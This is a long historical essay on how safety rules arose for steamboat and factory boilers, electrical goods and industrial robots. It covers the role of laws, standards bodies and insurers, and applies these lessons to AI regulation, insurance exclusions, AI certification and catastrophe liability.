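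### An inspection law without a standard, 1838

On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 of the 260 to 280 passengers dead or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. The Moselle can't be the whole explanation, because other explosions had already prompted Congress to start work in 1837. Brockman's book on the steamboat debates dates the initial bill to that December.

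The law left out almost all of the Institute's technical proposals. The U.S. Congress told federal district judges to appoint "skilled and competent" inspectors whenever a steamboat owner applied for one. The owner paid the inspector five dollars for the hull and five for the boilers. The inspector certified that the boilers were fit for use, but the law did not define fitness. Otherwise Congress relied on punishment after an accident. A burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence, and crew members whose misconduct killed someone could face a manslaughter charge.

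Ten years later the commissioner of patents, Edmund Burke, collected complaints about the law, and Mashaw summarises them. Judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the inspectors they appointed. Boats called at many ports, so captains could look for the most lenient inspector, and inspectors competed for the fees. Prosecutors brought only eighteen cases in the first decade and won nine convictions, and six of those convicted escaped some or all of their penalties.

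The few precise requirements also worked poorly. Crews had to open the safety valves whenever the boat stopped, which apparently could set off an explosion. Owners had to replace hemp steering ropes with iron rods or chains, which made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843.

### Detailed rules and salaried inspectors, 1852

At least 70 people died on 28 July 1852 in a disaster aboard the steamboat Henry Clay, which was racing a rival on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. Congress passed a much stricter law 33 days later. Again, the wreck was less important than the timing suggests. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, seven boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the preceding eight months. Much of the law's technical content was also older. A Senate committee had recommended many of the same provisions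 in 1840, in a report that counted 272 known accidents, 207 of them on the western rivers.

Congress's act of 30 August 1852 replaced "fit for use" with numerical limits. A new high-pressure boiler 42 inches wide, with iron plates a quarter of an inch thick, could work at up to 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors rated all other high-pressure boilers by comparing their strength with this one. Every year they had to test each high-pressure boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The Franklin Institute had recommended a test pressure twice as high, and Mashaw found no scientific basis for the reduction.

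The American standard was lax compared with the French one. For the same boiler, the French formula of 1828 gives a plate thickness of about 17 mm, while the American act set 6.35 mm. French rules also capped plates at 14 mm, so nobody could legally have built the boiler in France. If American iron was as strong as French engineers assumed theirs to be, the boiler had a safety margin of about four. But inspectors could now measure a boiler against the law, which they had been unable to do since 1838.

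The act also changed who did the inspecting, giving each major port two salaried inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers. Engineers and pilots needed a yearly licence, which the inspectors could revoke. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors, who oversaw the local ones and met at least once a year to make rules. They had already issued a substantial set of rules when the act took effect in January 1853. Within three months the Cincinnati inspectors had suspended pilots for failing to sound their bells and whistles regularly in fog.

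Steamboat crews resisted the new law at first. Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* describes a petition from captains, pilots and engineers, which the magazine believed was really meant to get the law repealed. Most boats still lacked the required lifeboats and extra valves. Congress kept the law but let inspectors excuse some owners for ninety days, as Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* reported.

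Deaths then fell, according to official figures, from 1,571 in the five years before the act to 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. These figures overstate the fall because the earlier one came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the earlier figure still leaves a fall of about 60 per cent, while steamboat traffic was growing. Mashaw also cites an unpublished statistical study by Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, which found that the act improved safety by speeding up a trend that ran from 1830 to 1869. On this evidence, the act reduced deaths but was not the only cause of the decline.

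### The Sultana and the law of 1871

The deadliest American steamboat disaster happened under this improved law. On 27 April 1865 boilers exploded on the Sultana, which was carrying more than 2,200 people up the Mississippi, most of them Union soldiers just out of Confederate prison camps. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts the number of dead at more than 1,500.

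Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, puts the death toll at over 1,700 and blames a badly repaired boiler, gross overcrowding, corruption and lax inspection, but ASME considers the cause of the explosion unknown. The 1852 act already covered both the boiler and the crowding. It barred inspectors from approving a boiler that age, use or bad workmanship had made dangerous, and barred boats from carrying more passengers than their certificates allowed.

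The text exempted ferries, tugs and freight boats, and the supervising inspectors repeatedly asked Congress to close that gap. Its penalty for overcrowding was also weak. The owner or master forfeited the fare and ten dollars for each extra passenger, but only if someone sued. The safety requirements did fully apply to the Sultana, which was a passenger boat. Stricter requirements would have done little for its passengers because officials were not applying the existing ones.

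Congress responded six years later with the 1871 act, which kept the inspectors and put a single official over them. *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, the U.S. Congress's later compilation of these laws, requires this official, the supervising inspector-general, to run the service under the Treasury, chair the supervising inspectors' meetings and receive all inspectors' reports. The 1871 act also extended licensing to ships' masters and other officers.

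### Lindsey's lesson for AI law

Lindsey draws on these acts to criticise SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The bill left important technical details to a state agency and a new board, much as the 1838 act left each inspector to decide what "safe" meant. Lindsey concludes that AI law should be specific, that a central expert body should enforce it, and that it should govern how people use AI systems as well as how companies build them.

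The failure of the 1838 act supports part of this. Its inspectors were a poor safeguard because they had no common standard and owners could choose and pay them. But two of the act's most specific requirements, on valves and steering chains, were mistakes, and only Congress could correct them. Mashaw attributes the success of the 1852 act mainly to its administrative provisions, which gave a permanent body of inspectors the power to fill gaps with their own rules. Lindsey criticises such delegation in SB 1047. The 1838 act let each inspector decide alone what was safe, whereas after 1852 a board made rules for all of them.

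Lindsey also exaggerates how much changed in 1871. The 1852 act already had a central body of nine supervising inspectors, who made national rules and heard appeals, and passenger limits also existed before 1871. Lindsey cites the absence of any later need for massive reform as evidence that central control worked, but gives no accident figures for the years after 1871. Having one responsible official plausibly made enforcement more consistent, but Lindsey does not establish that it did.

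A bigger problem with the advice to be specific is that it requires evidence. Congress could have written a detailed boiler law in 1838 because the Franklin Institute had done the experiments, but it lacked the will to use them. For many of the AI dangers that legislators worry about, nobody has an equivalent of the pressure test, and a precise number without good evidence could turn out like the steering chains.

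### Thousands of explosions on land

The steamboat acts did not cover factory boilers, which became more common and more dangerous. ASME reports 159 explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the society's first decade. By 1890 the country had about 100,000 boilers, and typical working pressure had risen to 80 pounds per square inch, from 30 in 1850.

Private inspection did not fill the gap. Fressoz notes that the Hartford boiler insurance company, founded in 1867, failed to attract customers and reduce the risk as insurers had in Britain and Germany. He gives rates of explosions and deaths for 1882 to 1892, and dividing one by the other gives the last column:

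| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers a year | Deaths per 10,000 boilers a year | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |

The figures cannot support a ranking of regulatory systems that puts American neglect at the bottom. France had dropped its thickness rule and its yearly state inspection in 1865, so its row does not measure the strict standard of the 1820s. Many American boilers stood in remote forest sawmills, which often had poor machinery and almost no supervision. A boiler law might have achieved little there, because inspectors would have had trouble finding the sawmills. The gap between the United States and the others is too wide to dismiss, but the table does not show how much of it a law would have closed.

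### The Grover shoe factory, 1905

Just before eight in the morning on 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. About 400 people were at work, 200 of them in a wing that collapsed. Many were trapped, and fire killed them before rescuers could free them. Fifty-eight people died and 117 others were injured. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010) reproduces an article about the disaster from *The Locomotive*, the Hartford company's magazine.

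Later accounts differ on the date of the explosion and the number of injured. ASME's *145 Years and Counting* gives 10 March, which was a Friday, but *The Locomotive*, writing within weeks of the explosion, gives Monday 20 March. *The Cooper Review*, a weekly Texas newspaper, carried the news from Brockton on 24 March 1905, which fits the later date. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) counts 150 injured, but 117 is the better figure because it comes from the contemporary report, and ASME gives it too.

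The Hartford company had insured and inspected the factory's boiler since 1891. An inspector examined the inside in December 1904 and found no defects, and as far as the records show, nobody used the boiler again until the day before it exploded. Massachusetts already required boilers to have a fusible plug, which would melt if the water fell too low. The plug was intact after the explosion, so low water was not the cause.

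The likely cause was a crack in a *lap joint*, where the edges of two plates overlap and are riveted together. Such a crack starts between the plates, where nobody can see it, and may go most of the way through the metal before it leaks. The company had an obvious interest in calling the crack undetectable, but two state inspectors and three insurance inspectors told the inquest that no known test would have found it. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and morally blamed whoever had designed this type of boiler.

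Inspection had failed at Brockton, so a rule to prevent another such explosion had to change how makers built boilers. In Britain, by contrast, frequent inspection had looked like the best remedy for worn boilers.

### Why this explosion led to a law

At the rates in the table, the country's 100,000 boilers would have killed about 290 people a year around 1890, five times the Grover death toll. Those deaths led to very little law. The average explosion killed one or two people, usually workers, in a place most legislators had never seen. Mashaw gives a similar reason that steamboats got federal rules much earlier than factories and locomotives: a single explosion on a crowded boat killed far more people.

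Jurisdiction also mattered, because Congress had clear authority over navigation between states, while safety on land was traditionally left to the states. A national total of 290 deaths was therefore spread over dozens of legislatures, each of which saw only a few. After the Grover disaster, one legislature faced 58 deaths at once. Its state already had boiler inspectors, and the inquest identified a specific defect.

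The death toll alone doesn't explain it, however. The Sultana explosion killed more than twenty-five times as many people, yet Congress waited six years to act. ASME suggests that the country was too preoccupied with rebuilding after the Civil War to care much. But the size of an accident does affect who notices it. A legal threshold of 50 deaths in one event, like the one in recent American AI legislation, would have included the Grover explosion and missed nearly all the other boiler explosions.

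### From state rules to a national code

Massachusetts created a five-member Board of Boiler Rules in 1907, and the board published its rules in 1908. The rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and covered, among other things, the performance of plugs and rivets. (One of ASME's two histories credits the society with assembling the board in 1906, but the other credits the state, which is more plausible because the board's rules had legal force.)

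They did not end explosions in the state. In December 1910 a boiler at an ice company near Pittsfield blew up and killed at least 17 people. According to a newspaper report reproduced in US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*, the engineer, who was killed, had told his son he did not think the boiler was fit to run.

Once one state had its own rule, makers who sold in several states also faced the prospect of a different rule in each. ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a common code, and in 1915 it published the 114-page *Rules for the Construction of Stationary Boilers and for Allowable Working Pressures*, dated 1914. Some manufacturers objected to the pressure limits, and railway managers wanted separate inspection rules for their engines. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of underhanded dealing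 and of promoting state control of boiler design.

Jim Templin, a steam enthusiast who commented on the reproduced article, objects that carefully made lap joints were safe and that the real cause of the cracks was punching rivet holes, which hardened the metal around them. In his account, the code required new boilers to have *butt straps*, in which the plates meet edge to edge under a riveted cover strip, partly because an inspector could see the type of joint but not how the maker had formed the holes. Templin is an amateur defending a type of boiler he likes, so his account calls for some caution. If he is right, the committee made the same kind of choice as the French engineers who regulated thickness because they could not measure the quality of iron.

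ASME was a private society and could not punish anyone for ignoring its code. The code became binding when legislatures wrote it into law, as most American states and Canadian provinces eventually did. State officials could then act against makers who sold boilers there without following it. Adopting the 114-page code spared each legislature from writing its own and gave makers one design standard for many markets. Because each state decided separately whether to adopt it, a boiler built in 1915 could be legal to install in one state and illegal in another.

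## Insurers as authors of safety requirements for machines, electrical goods and AI

Insurers seem to have made British boilers safer. The Hartford company did similar work in the United States but had too few customers to affect the national figures. Whether insurance produces safety requirements depends on who has to pay for an accident and on whether an insurer can estimate the amount in advance.

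### How an insurer comes to write a requirement

The process usually starts with liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. A factory owner who must compensate injured workers can pay a fixed premium to an insurer, which then pays the claims. Without that duty, the owner has no reason to buy the insurance. The insurer sets the premium by estimating how often claims will occur and how large they will be, then adding its costs and profit. To tell careful customers from careless ones, it sends inspectors or asks for test results. It can then charge careless customers more, refuse to renew their policies, or make a safeguard a condition of the policy. In making that condition, the insurer writes a safety requirement that the owner must meet to stay insured.

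Insurance also weakens the motive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. This problem, which economists call *moral hazard*, was why the Manchester Steam Users' Association at first refused to insure the boilers it inspected. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that the cover encourages. To prevent losses, insurers can make customers pay the first part of each loss, fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But Trout also cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risks to win market share, or encouraging customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information.

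Insurers can set safety requirements only under four conditions. Losses must be frequent enough to learn from. Insurers must be able to measure what makes one customer riskier than another, such as the age of a boiler. They must be able to pay the largest total of claims that could arrive at once. And customers must want the cover, or the law must make them buy it. British boiler insurers met the first three conditions, but too few customers wanted cover.

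### Workers' compensation and the guarded machine

In American factories before about 1910, liability was too weak to start this process. An injured worker had to sue, and the employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had been careless, that a fellow worker had caused the injury, or that the danger was a normal part of the job. By one estimate, only one in eight workers who sued received anything. Crystal Eastman's *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910) counted 526 deaths at work in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in the year from July 1906, including 195 in steel mills.

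Workers' compensation replaced injury lawsuits with a fixed scale of payments. The employer paid for almost any injury at work, regardless of fault, and the worker gave up the right to sue for more. Germany introduced such a system in 1884 and Britain in 1897, and most American states followed in the 1910s. What an American employer paid for a worker's death rose from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand, and in many cases insurance premiums rose as much as fivefold.

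A guard on a machine could now save money. Companies set up safety departments, whose engineers enclosed gears and belts, fitted locks that kept a machine from starting while its guard was open, and put railings on walkways. Insurers inspected factories, did their own safety research and passed on what they had learned from other customers. A factory could get a guard before its first accident because its insurer had already paid for the same kind of accident elsewhere. State inspectors could not have done this work, since most states had fewer than one inspector per thousand workshops.

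Some insurers at first charged every firm in an industry the same rate, so a small employer who bought machine guards paid as much as one who did not. Insurers later tied premiums partly to each employer's own record and gave discounts for particular safety measures. The largest companies paid their own claims, so they kept all the savings from preventing accidents.

The historian Mark Aldrich collected injury rates for a few industries and for the chemical company DuPont:

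| Industry or company | Injuries per million hours worked, first year | Last year | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 43.2 (1912) | 1.9 (1937) | 96% |
| Portland cement | 97.0 (1909) | 4.3 (1939) | 96% |
| Steel | 80.8 (1907) | 9.7 (1939) | 88% |
| Paper and pulp | 46.3 (1920) | 15.2 (1939) | 67% |

Compensation laws do not explain all of this. US Steel and DuPont were among the companies that started safety programmes before the laws changed. Employees also worked shorter weeks and stayed longer in their jobs, which matters because one steel company found that employees in their first 30 days had accidents at twelve times the average rate. After allowing for turnover and hours, Aldrich estimates that better technology and practices cut injury rates by 3.7 per cent a year between 1926 and 1945, or by about half in total.

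*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI, cites this halving as evidence that insurers' inspectors made work safer. But the estimate does not separate the inspectors' effect from that of employers' own engineers, or of electric motors, which replaced the belts and shafts that caught workers' clothing. It also starts after most states had changed their laws, so it can't be used to compare the periods before and after. The laws probably did make factories safer, because they gave employers a strong new motive to prevent accidents and employers visibly acted on it, but these figures can't establish how much safer.

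### Electrical fires and the Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers took an interest in electricity without needing a change in the law. A building's owner bears the loss when it burns and so has a reason to insure it, which meant insurers were already paying for fires when electric lighting arrived. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, published rules for installing electric lights, and buildings that complied got cheaper cover. Electrical engineers in London published rules for preventing fires from electric lighting in 1882. In 1894 American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to research electrical hazards, write technical standards and test products. The first National Electrical Code, a common set of wiring rules, followed in 1897, and in 1898 UL published a list of approved devices and fittings.

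These dates give only a rough idea of how much came from fires and how much from laboratory tests. The New York rules predate the laboratory by thirteen years, so they had to be based on early fires and on what electricians already knew about overheating wires. The London rules seem to have owed more to worry about bad wiring than to any famous disaster. From 1894 a laboratory could test for hazards that insurers had learned about from fires, by making a switch or socket fail on purpose, and withhold approval before anyone installed it. The basic wiring rules therefore came mainly from experience, while the detailed product requirements came increasingly from tests.

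A newer device, the arc-fault circuit interrupter, has a similar history. It cuts the current when it detects sparking in damaged wiring. Fires from faulty wiring were already well known, and in 1996 American homes had more than 63,000 fires involving electrical failure. According to Trout and colleagues, UL investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard in late 1996, and the National Electrical Code required the device from 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. By 2019 the yearly number of these home fires had fallen 27 per cent, to about 46,000. Trout and colleagues take this as evidence that the standards save lives, but wiring codes mostly apply to new work, so many older houses would still have lacked the device in 2019. One would also need to know whether electrical fires declined faster than other house fires before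 crediting the device with the fall.

UL could not legally force anyone to follow its standards, but insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect its mark. Wiring codes, which public authorities could enforce, then required some products to be approved by a recognised tester such as UL. ASME, also a private body, did the technical work for its boiler code, which then became law in much the same way.

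Fire insurers mainly wrote rules about the harm they paid for. A fire policy pays nothing when an overhead wire kills someone in the street. In New York, the city government responded to such deaths by having the wires buried. Much of the city's electric lighting was off during the winter of 1889–90 while this went on.

### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Insurers first became exposed to AI risks, as they had to electrical risks, through policies they had already sold. An insurer may have to pay for harm caused by an AI system under a general liability policy that never mentions AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and describes how insurers have begun to end it, mostly by excluding AI risks from coverage.

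The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard wording that most American general liability policies build on. Its form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as any machine-based system that learns from data and can create content or responses. Two other forms exclude only some of these claims. Some insurers exclude more. According to Policyholder Pulse, a blog on insurance law, the insurer Berkley has an exclusion for policies covering directors and professional errors that bars claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

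State filings are the best evidence of how widely insurers have adopted generative AI exclusions, because insurers have to submit new wordings to regulators. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that there were 4,078 filing records for these exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 were in force. The count was compiled by an insurance marketplace that may benefit from customers' alarm, but the filings are official records.

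Estimates of the share of exclusions that regulators approve differ widely. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives more than 80 per cent, while *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big “I”, an association of insurance agents, gives just over 41 per cent for January to late April. Regulators had refused fewer than 1 per cent in that period, so the second figure is probably lower because many filings were still awaiting a decision. Approved exclusions may also go unused, since insurers often file wordings to keep in reserve. A lawyer quoted in Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected that nobody would know how widely insurers apply the exclusions until customers renewed their policies.

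Claims from people with a commercial interest need more caution. Erin Kenneally, interviewed by Hinton (2026) in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with the evidence to price AI risk, so this figure cannot replace insurers' own claims data. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that the head of Marsh, a broker, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers benefit when cover is available, but the warning is reasonable because a builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim that arose from that estimate.

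A blanket exclusion of AI does little for safety, because it gives a careful company no way to qualify for cover. When a British insurer refused to cover a worn boiler, the owner learned that something was wrong with it and could repair it and apply again. AI exclusions may change, because analysts quoted by Big “I” expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an auditor can check. Those conditions would be safety requirements like the ones boiler insurers set.

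Insurers have difficulty here because, as Lyons notes, they have little loss history to work from. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that many of the excluded risks can be insured elsewhere in the market, and concludes that particular insurers are choosing not to carry them on their older policies.

### Cover tied to a standard

Other insurers sell explicit cover for AI. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* names Munich Re and the start-up Armilla, which works with the Lloyd's insurance market in London. In September 2026 CFC followed Beazley in offering AI cover, adding it to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). The highest limits on such policies are $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues.

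The closest thing to UL in this market is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) first released it in 2025 and revises it every quarter. To limit false statements, for example, the standard calls for filters that check an agent's answers against source material, and for citations that users can follow. An agent must also reach set scores in tests that outside evaluators repeat each quarter. By contrast, ISO 42001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (not the insurance ISO), requires reliability testing but sets no scores. AIUC-1 is a partial exception to the criticism in *Bounding the Black Box* that AI standards regulate process instead of performance.

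Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that in August 2026 Lovable became the first platform for coding agents to obtain the certificate, which comes with insurance from Lloyd's. Lovable adopted the standard by contract, before any large accident with such agents. Much of the standard's content, however, comes from experience, since it draws on public collections of known attacks, losses and remedies.

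Most of this description of AIUC-1 comes from Trout and colleagues. Three of them, including the lead author, work for AIUC, which they disclose. They also acknowledge that the standard is burdensome and keeps changing. The better test of a safety standard is whether certified agents cause fewer losses than similar uncertified ones. Even that comparison could make the standard look more effective than it is, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, just as careful owners were more likely to have their boilers inspected.

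The comparison requires claims data that identify AI losses. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in policies that do not mention AI. Insurers may record a claim under one of these policies as a cyber loss or a professional error. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database of incidents and claims, and separate reporting of AI premiums and losses to regulators. American researchers set a precedent in medicine when they used insurers' malpractice claims to develop safer anaesthesia practices, which helped to reduce deaths and premiums.

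### A $1 million loss and a $100 billion loss

Insurance works much better for ordinary losses than for catastrophes, and simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a loss of $1 million, while a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of $100 billion. The expected yearly costs are:

$1,000,000 × 1/100 = $10,000

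$100,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = $10,000,000

An insurer could in principle charge each developer its expected cost plus a margin. If it had 10,000 customers like the first, with independent losses, it should receive about 100 claims a year and pay about $100 million. In most years it would receive between 80 and 120 claims. If the true chance of a claim were 2 in 100, it would receive about 200 and discover its mistake within a year.

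No such check exists for the frontier model. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the chance of fifty years without one is 99.5 per cent. If the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, the figure is still 95 per cent, although the correct premium would be ten times as high. Fifty years of claims records would therefore barely help the insurer to choose between the two. The insurer also could not save up for the loss, because premiums of $10 million a year would take 10,000 years to reach $100 billion. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain, but not much beyond that.

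Ordinary losses can also become a catastrophe if they happen together. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 per cent of business deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of customers at once. If the 10,000 customers in the example all depend on one model, with a 1 in 100 chance each year of a defect that harms them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay a hundred times that amount at once.

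Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model for now. This would protect insurers but remove their reason to press model developers for safer models, and AIUC-1 contains no controls for those developers. The emerging insurance market therefore puts most of its pressure on businesses that use AI and little on the companies that build the most powerful systems.

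### Compulsory cover and state backing

One proposed remedy is to make developers buy insurance against catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $20 billion runs the $100 billion risk above, its own expected loss is only $2 million a year, and the public bears the other $8 million. Compulsory insurance would make the company pay for more of the risk in advance.

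Trout argues for a narrow version of this, in which a specialised insurer covers a few large AI developers for catastrophes only. The insurer would ideally be a *mutual*, owned by its customers, so that each developer would have a financial reason to care about the others' precautions. The law would not let a developer insure only with its own subsidiary, because the developer would then still bear the risk. Trout works for AIUC and so has a stake in AI insurance, although AIUC did not fund the article.

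Compulsory insurance would give insurers enough customers, but they would still lack evidence about the risk. Trout and colleagues propose using test results in place of some of the missing claims data. This could work for a customer-service agent that sometimes invents refund policies, because a tester can run thousands of realistic conversations and count the errors. But a catastrophe from a frontier model may depend on a chain of events that no test includes. The insurer would also need deep access to the developer, and Brundage and colleagues judge that the most demanding levels of AI auditing are not yet feasible. Compulsory insurance might still improve safety if the insurer employed good engineers, but the premium would reflect their judgement more than measured risk.

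Nuclear power offers a model for losses too large for private insurers. Electric utilities would not invest in reactors without a limit on their potential losses, and Congress provided one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, before any accident at an American commercial reactor. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the arrangement, in which operators are liable regardless of fault, insurers share the risk through pools, and the federal government backs them. Under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, compensation comes in layers of at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

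This arrangement was clearly made before the harm, but it mostly settles who pays. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that a cap on liability does not limit the danger. The three layers of the Paris Convention add up to €1.5 billion, which would cover less than 2 per cent of the $100 billion loss in the example. A cap also reduces what a careless company stands to lose. The state can make up for this by offering the cap only to companies that meet its safety requirements, as Kierans and colleagues suggest for AI, but then officials, rather than insurers, have to write and enforce those requirements.

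The nuclear comparison has other weaknesses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* records objections that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect and is developing in uncertain directions. A reactor also has one site and one operator to hold liable, whereas thousands of businesses may use and modify the same AI model. Still, governments often end up paying for disasters that insurers will not cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew from terrorism risk, and construction projects and airlines stopped until governments stepped in. A government that agrees the terms of its cover beforehand can at least ask for precautions in return.

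### Standards and the duty of care

Courts can also give a voluntary standard legal weight. In negligence cases, American courts often look to customs and standards to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. Common practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues cite, a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver, although most tugboats lacked one too. A receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

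American courts often use the *Hand formula*, named after the judge Learned Hand, in such cases. A defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. In the frontier model example, a precaution that halves the risk is worth up to $5 million a year. If the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the same precaution is worth up to $50 million a year, so a court, like an insurer, has the problem of estimating that chance. A recognised standard helps the court because it sets out precautions that experts already consider reasonable.

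Kierans and colleagues argue that this already gives some legal force to the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST. Trout and colleagues also expect courts to use the framework, because courts in cybersecurity cases have preferred NIST's free guidance to certificates under an international standard. They add that a certificate will almost never decide a case alone. Legislators could give certificates more weight by letting companies use them as a defence, and some recent American bills contain liability rules of their own. But a poor standard, written too early, would then protect companies that follow it, much as the French boiler stamp may have protected owners who neglected maintenance.

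Liability for AI is also less settled than it was for factory injuries after workers' compensation. The European Commission, for example, abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in early 2025. Courts can clarify the law case by case, but only after someone has been harmed. A company may adopt a standard earlier because it fears a lawsuit, which can work well for harms it could afford to pay for, but less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

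## Industrial robots, from the first deaths to contact limits

Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) tells the stories of three men whom robots killed between 1979 and 1984. Their deaths affected later practice, but the title is only partly right, because some safety measures came before the deaths. An engineer had presented draft safety requirements for robots by 1977, and all three men died at plants that already had some safeguard against this kind of accident. German accident insurers later paid for experiments on pain so that robots built to work in contact with people would have contact limits before they had an accident record.

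### Three deaths

Robert Williams, who was 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant kept its castings in a five-storey automated store, where one-ton vehicles with mechanical arms moved them to and from the shelves. On 25 January 1979 the system was giving wrong stock readings, and Williams climbed to the third level to fetch parts by hand. One of the vehicles struck him from behind and killed him. (Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals gives the date as 26 January.)

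In 1983 a jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay Williams's family $10 million. The family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn that it was close, according to the Computer History Museum's *Robot Kills Auto Worker*. A lockout procedure existed for shutting the machine down before anyone went in, but Hackaday reports that nobody had taught it to Williams. Litton, which stood to benefit from this claim, said much the same when it tried to recover its costs from Ford. If this is true, the plant had a safety rule but failed to apply it.

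Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. Opening the fence around the robot he went to repair would have cut its power. Urada climbed over the fence and apparently started the robot by accident, and it pinned him against another machine. His colleagues did not know how to stop it. Investigators concluded that the workers did not know the machines well enough and that the robots were regulated too little. The plant then put man-high fences around its two remaining robots.

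The third man, a 34-year-old die-cast operator in Michigan, died in July 1984. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the investigation by NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research. The robot took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and put them in a press. Safety rails stood on two sides, with an interlocked gate that would stop the robot if opened, but there was a gap of 32 inches at one end of the rails and 19 inches at the other. The operator got inside while the robot was running, perhaps to clear scrap from the floor with an air hose. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole and kept pressing because the robot had not completed its programmed movement.

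The company had installed the pole as a safety device, to stop the arm if it swung out of control. Nobody had noticed that the pole created another hazard by leaving a place where the rear of the robot could crush someone.

Sanderson and colleagues think the main cause may have been the operator's behaviour, since he had taken a week's training course a few weeks earlier and his colleagues had warned him to stay out. But their findings point at least as strongly to the layout. The rails left enough room to walk through, so safety depended mostly on people choosing to stay out. After the accident, the company replaced the rails with a chain-link fence that covered the gaps.

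### Why "first" depends on the definition of a robot

Sanderson and colleagues call the 1984 death the first publicly documented robot fatality in the United States. The CDC notice *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* also calls it the first documented case, based on the information NIOSH had. Neither mentions Williams, who had died in the same state five years earlier and whose family's court victory had made national news.

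NIOSH may have missed the case, or it may have had a narrower idea of what counts as a robot. The American trade association of the time defined a robot as a reprogrammable, multifunctional manipulator that moves materials, parts or tools through variable programmed motions. The Ford machine stored and fetched castings, so one could call it automated warehouse equipment, though the Michigan court called the place a "robotic storage area".

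The same uncertainty affects the number of robots. CDC estimated that American workplaces had 6,200 in 1982, or 22 per cent of the world total, which implies about 28,000 worldwide. In the same year, *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982) put the number in Japan alone at more than 90,000. This is probably because the Japanese industrial standard included simple machines that repeat one fixed sequence, and even manipulators that a person operates by hand. Some Americans wanted to count only more advanced machines. The two countries' accident rates per robot could therefore differ several times over even if safety were the same.

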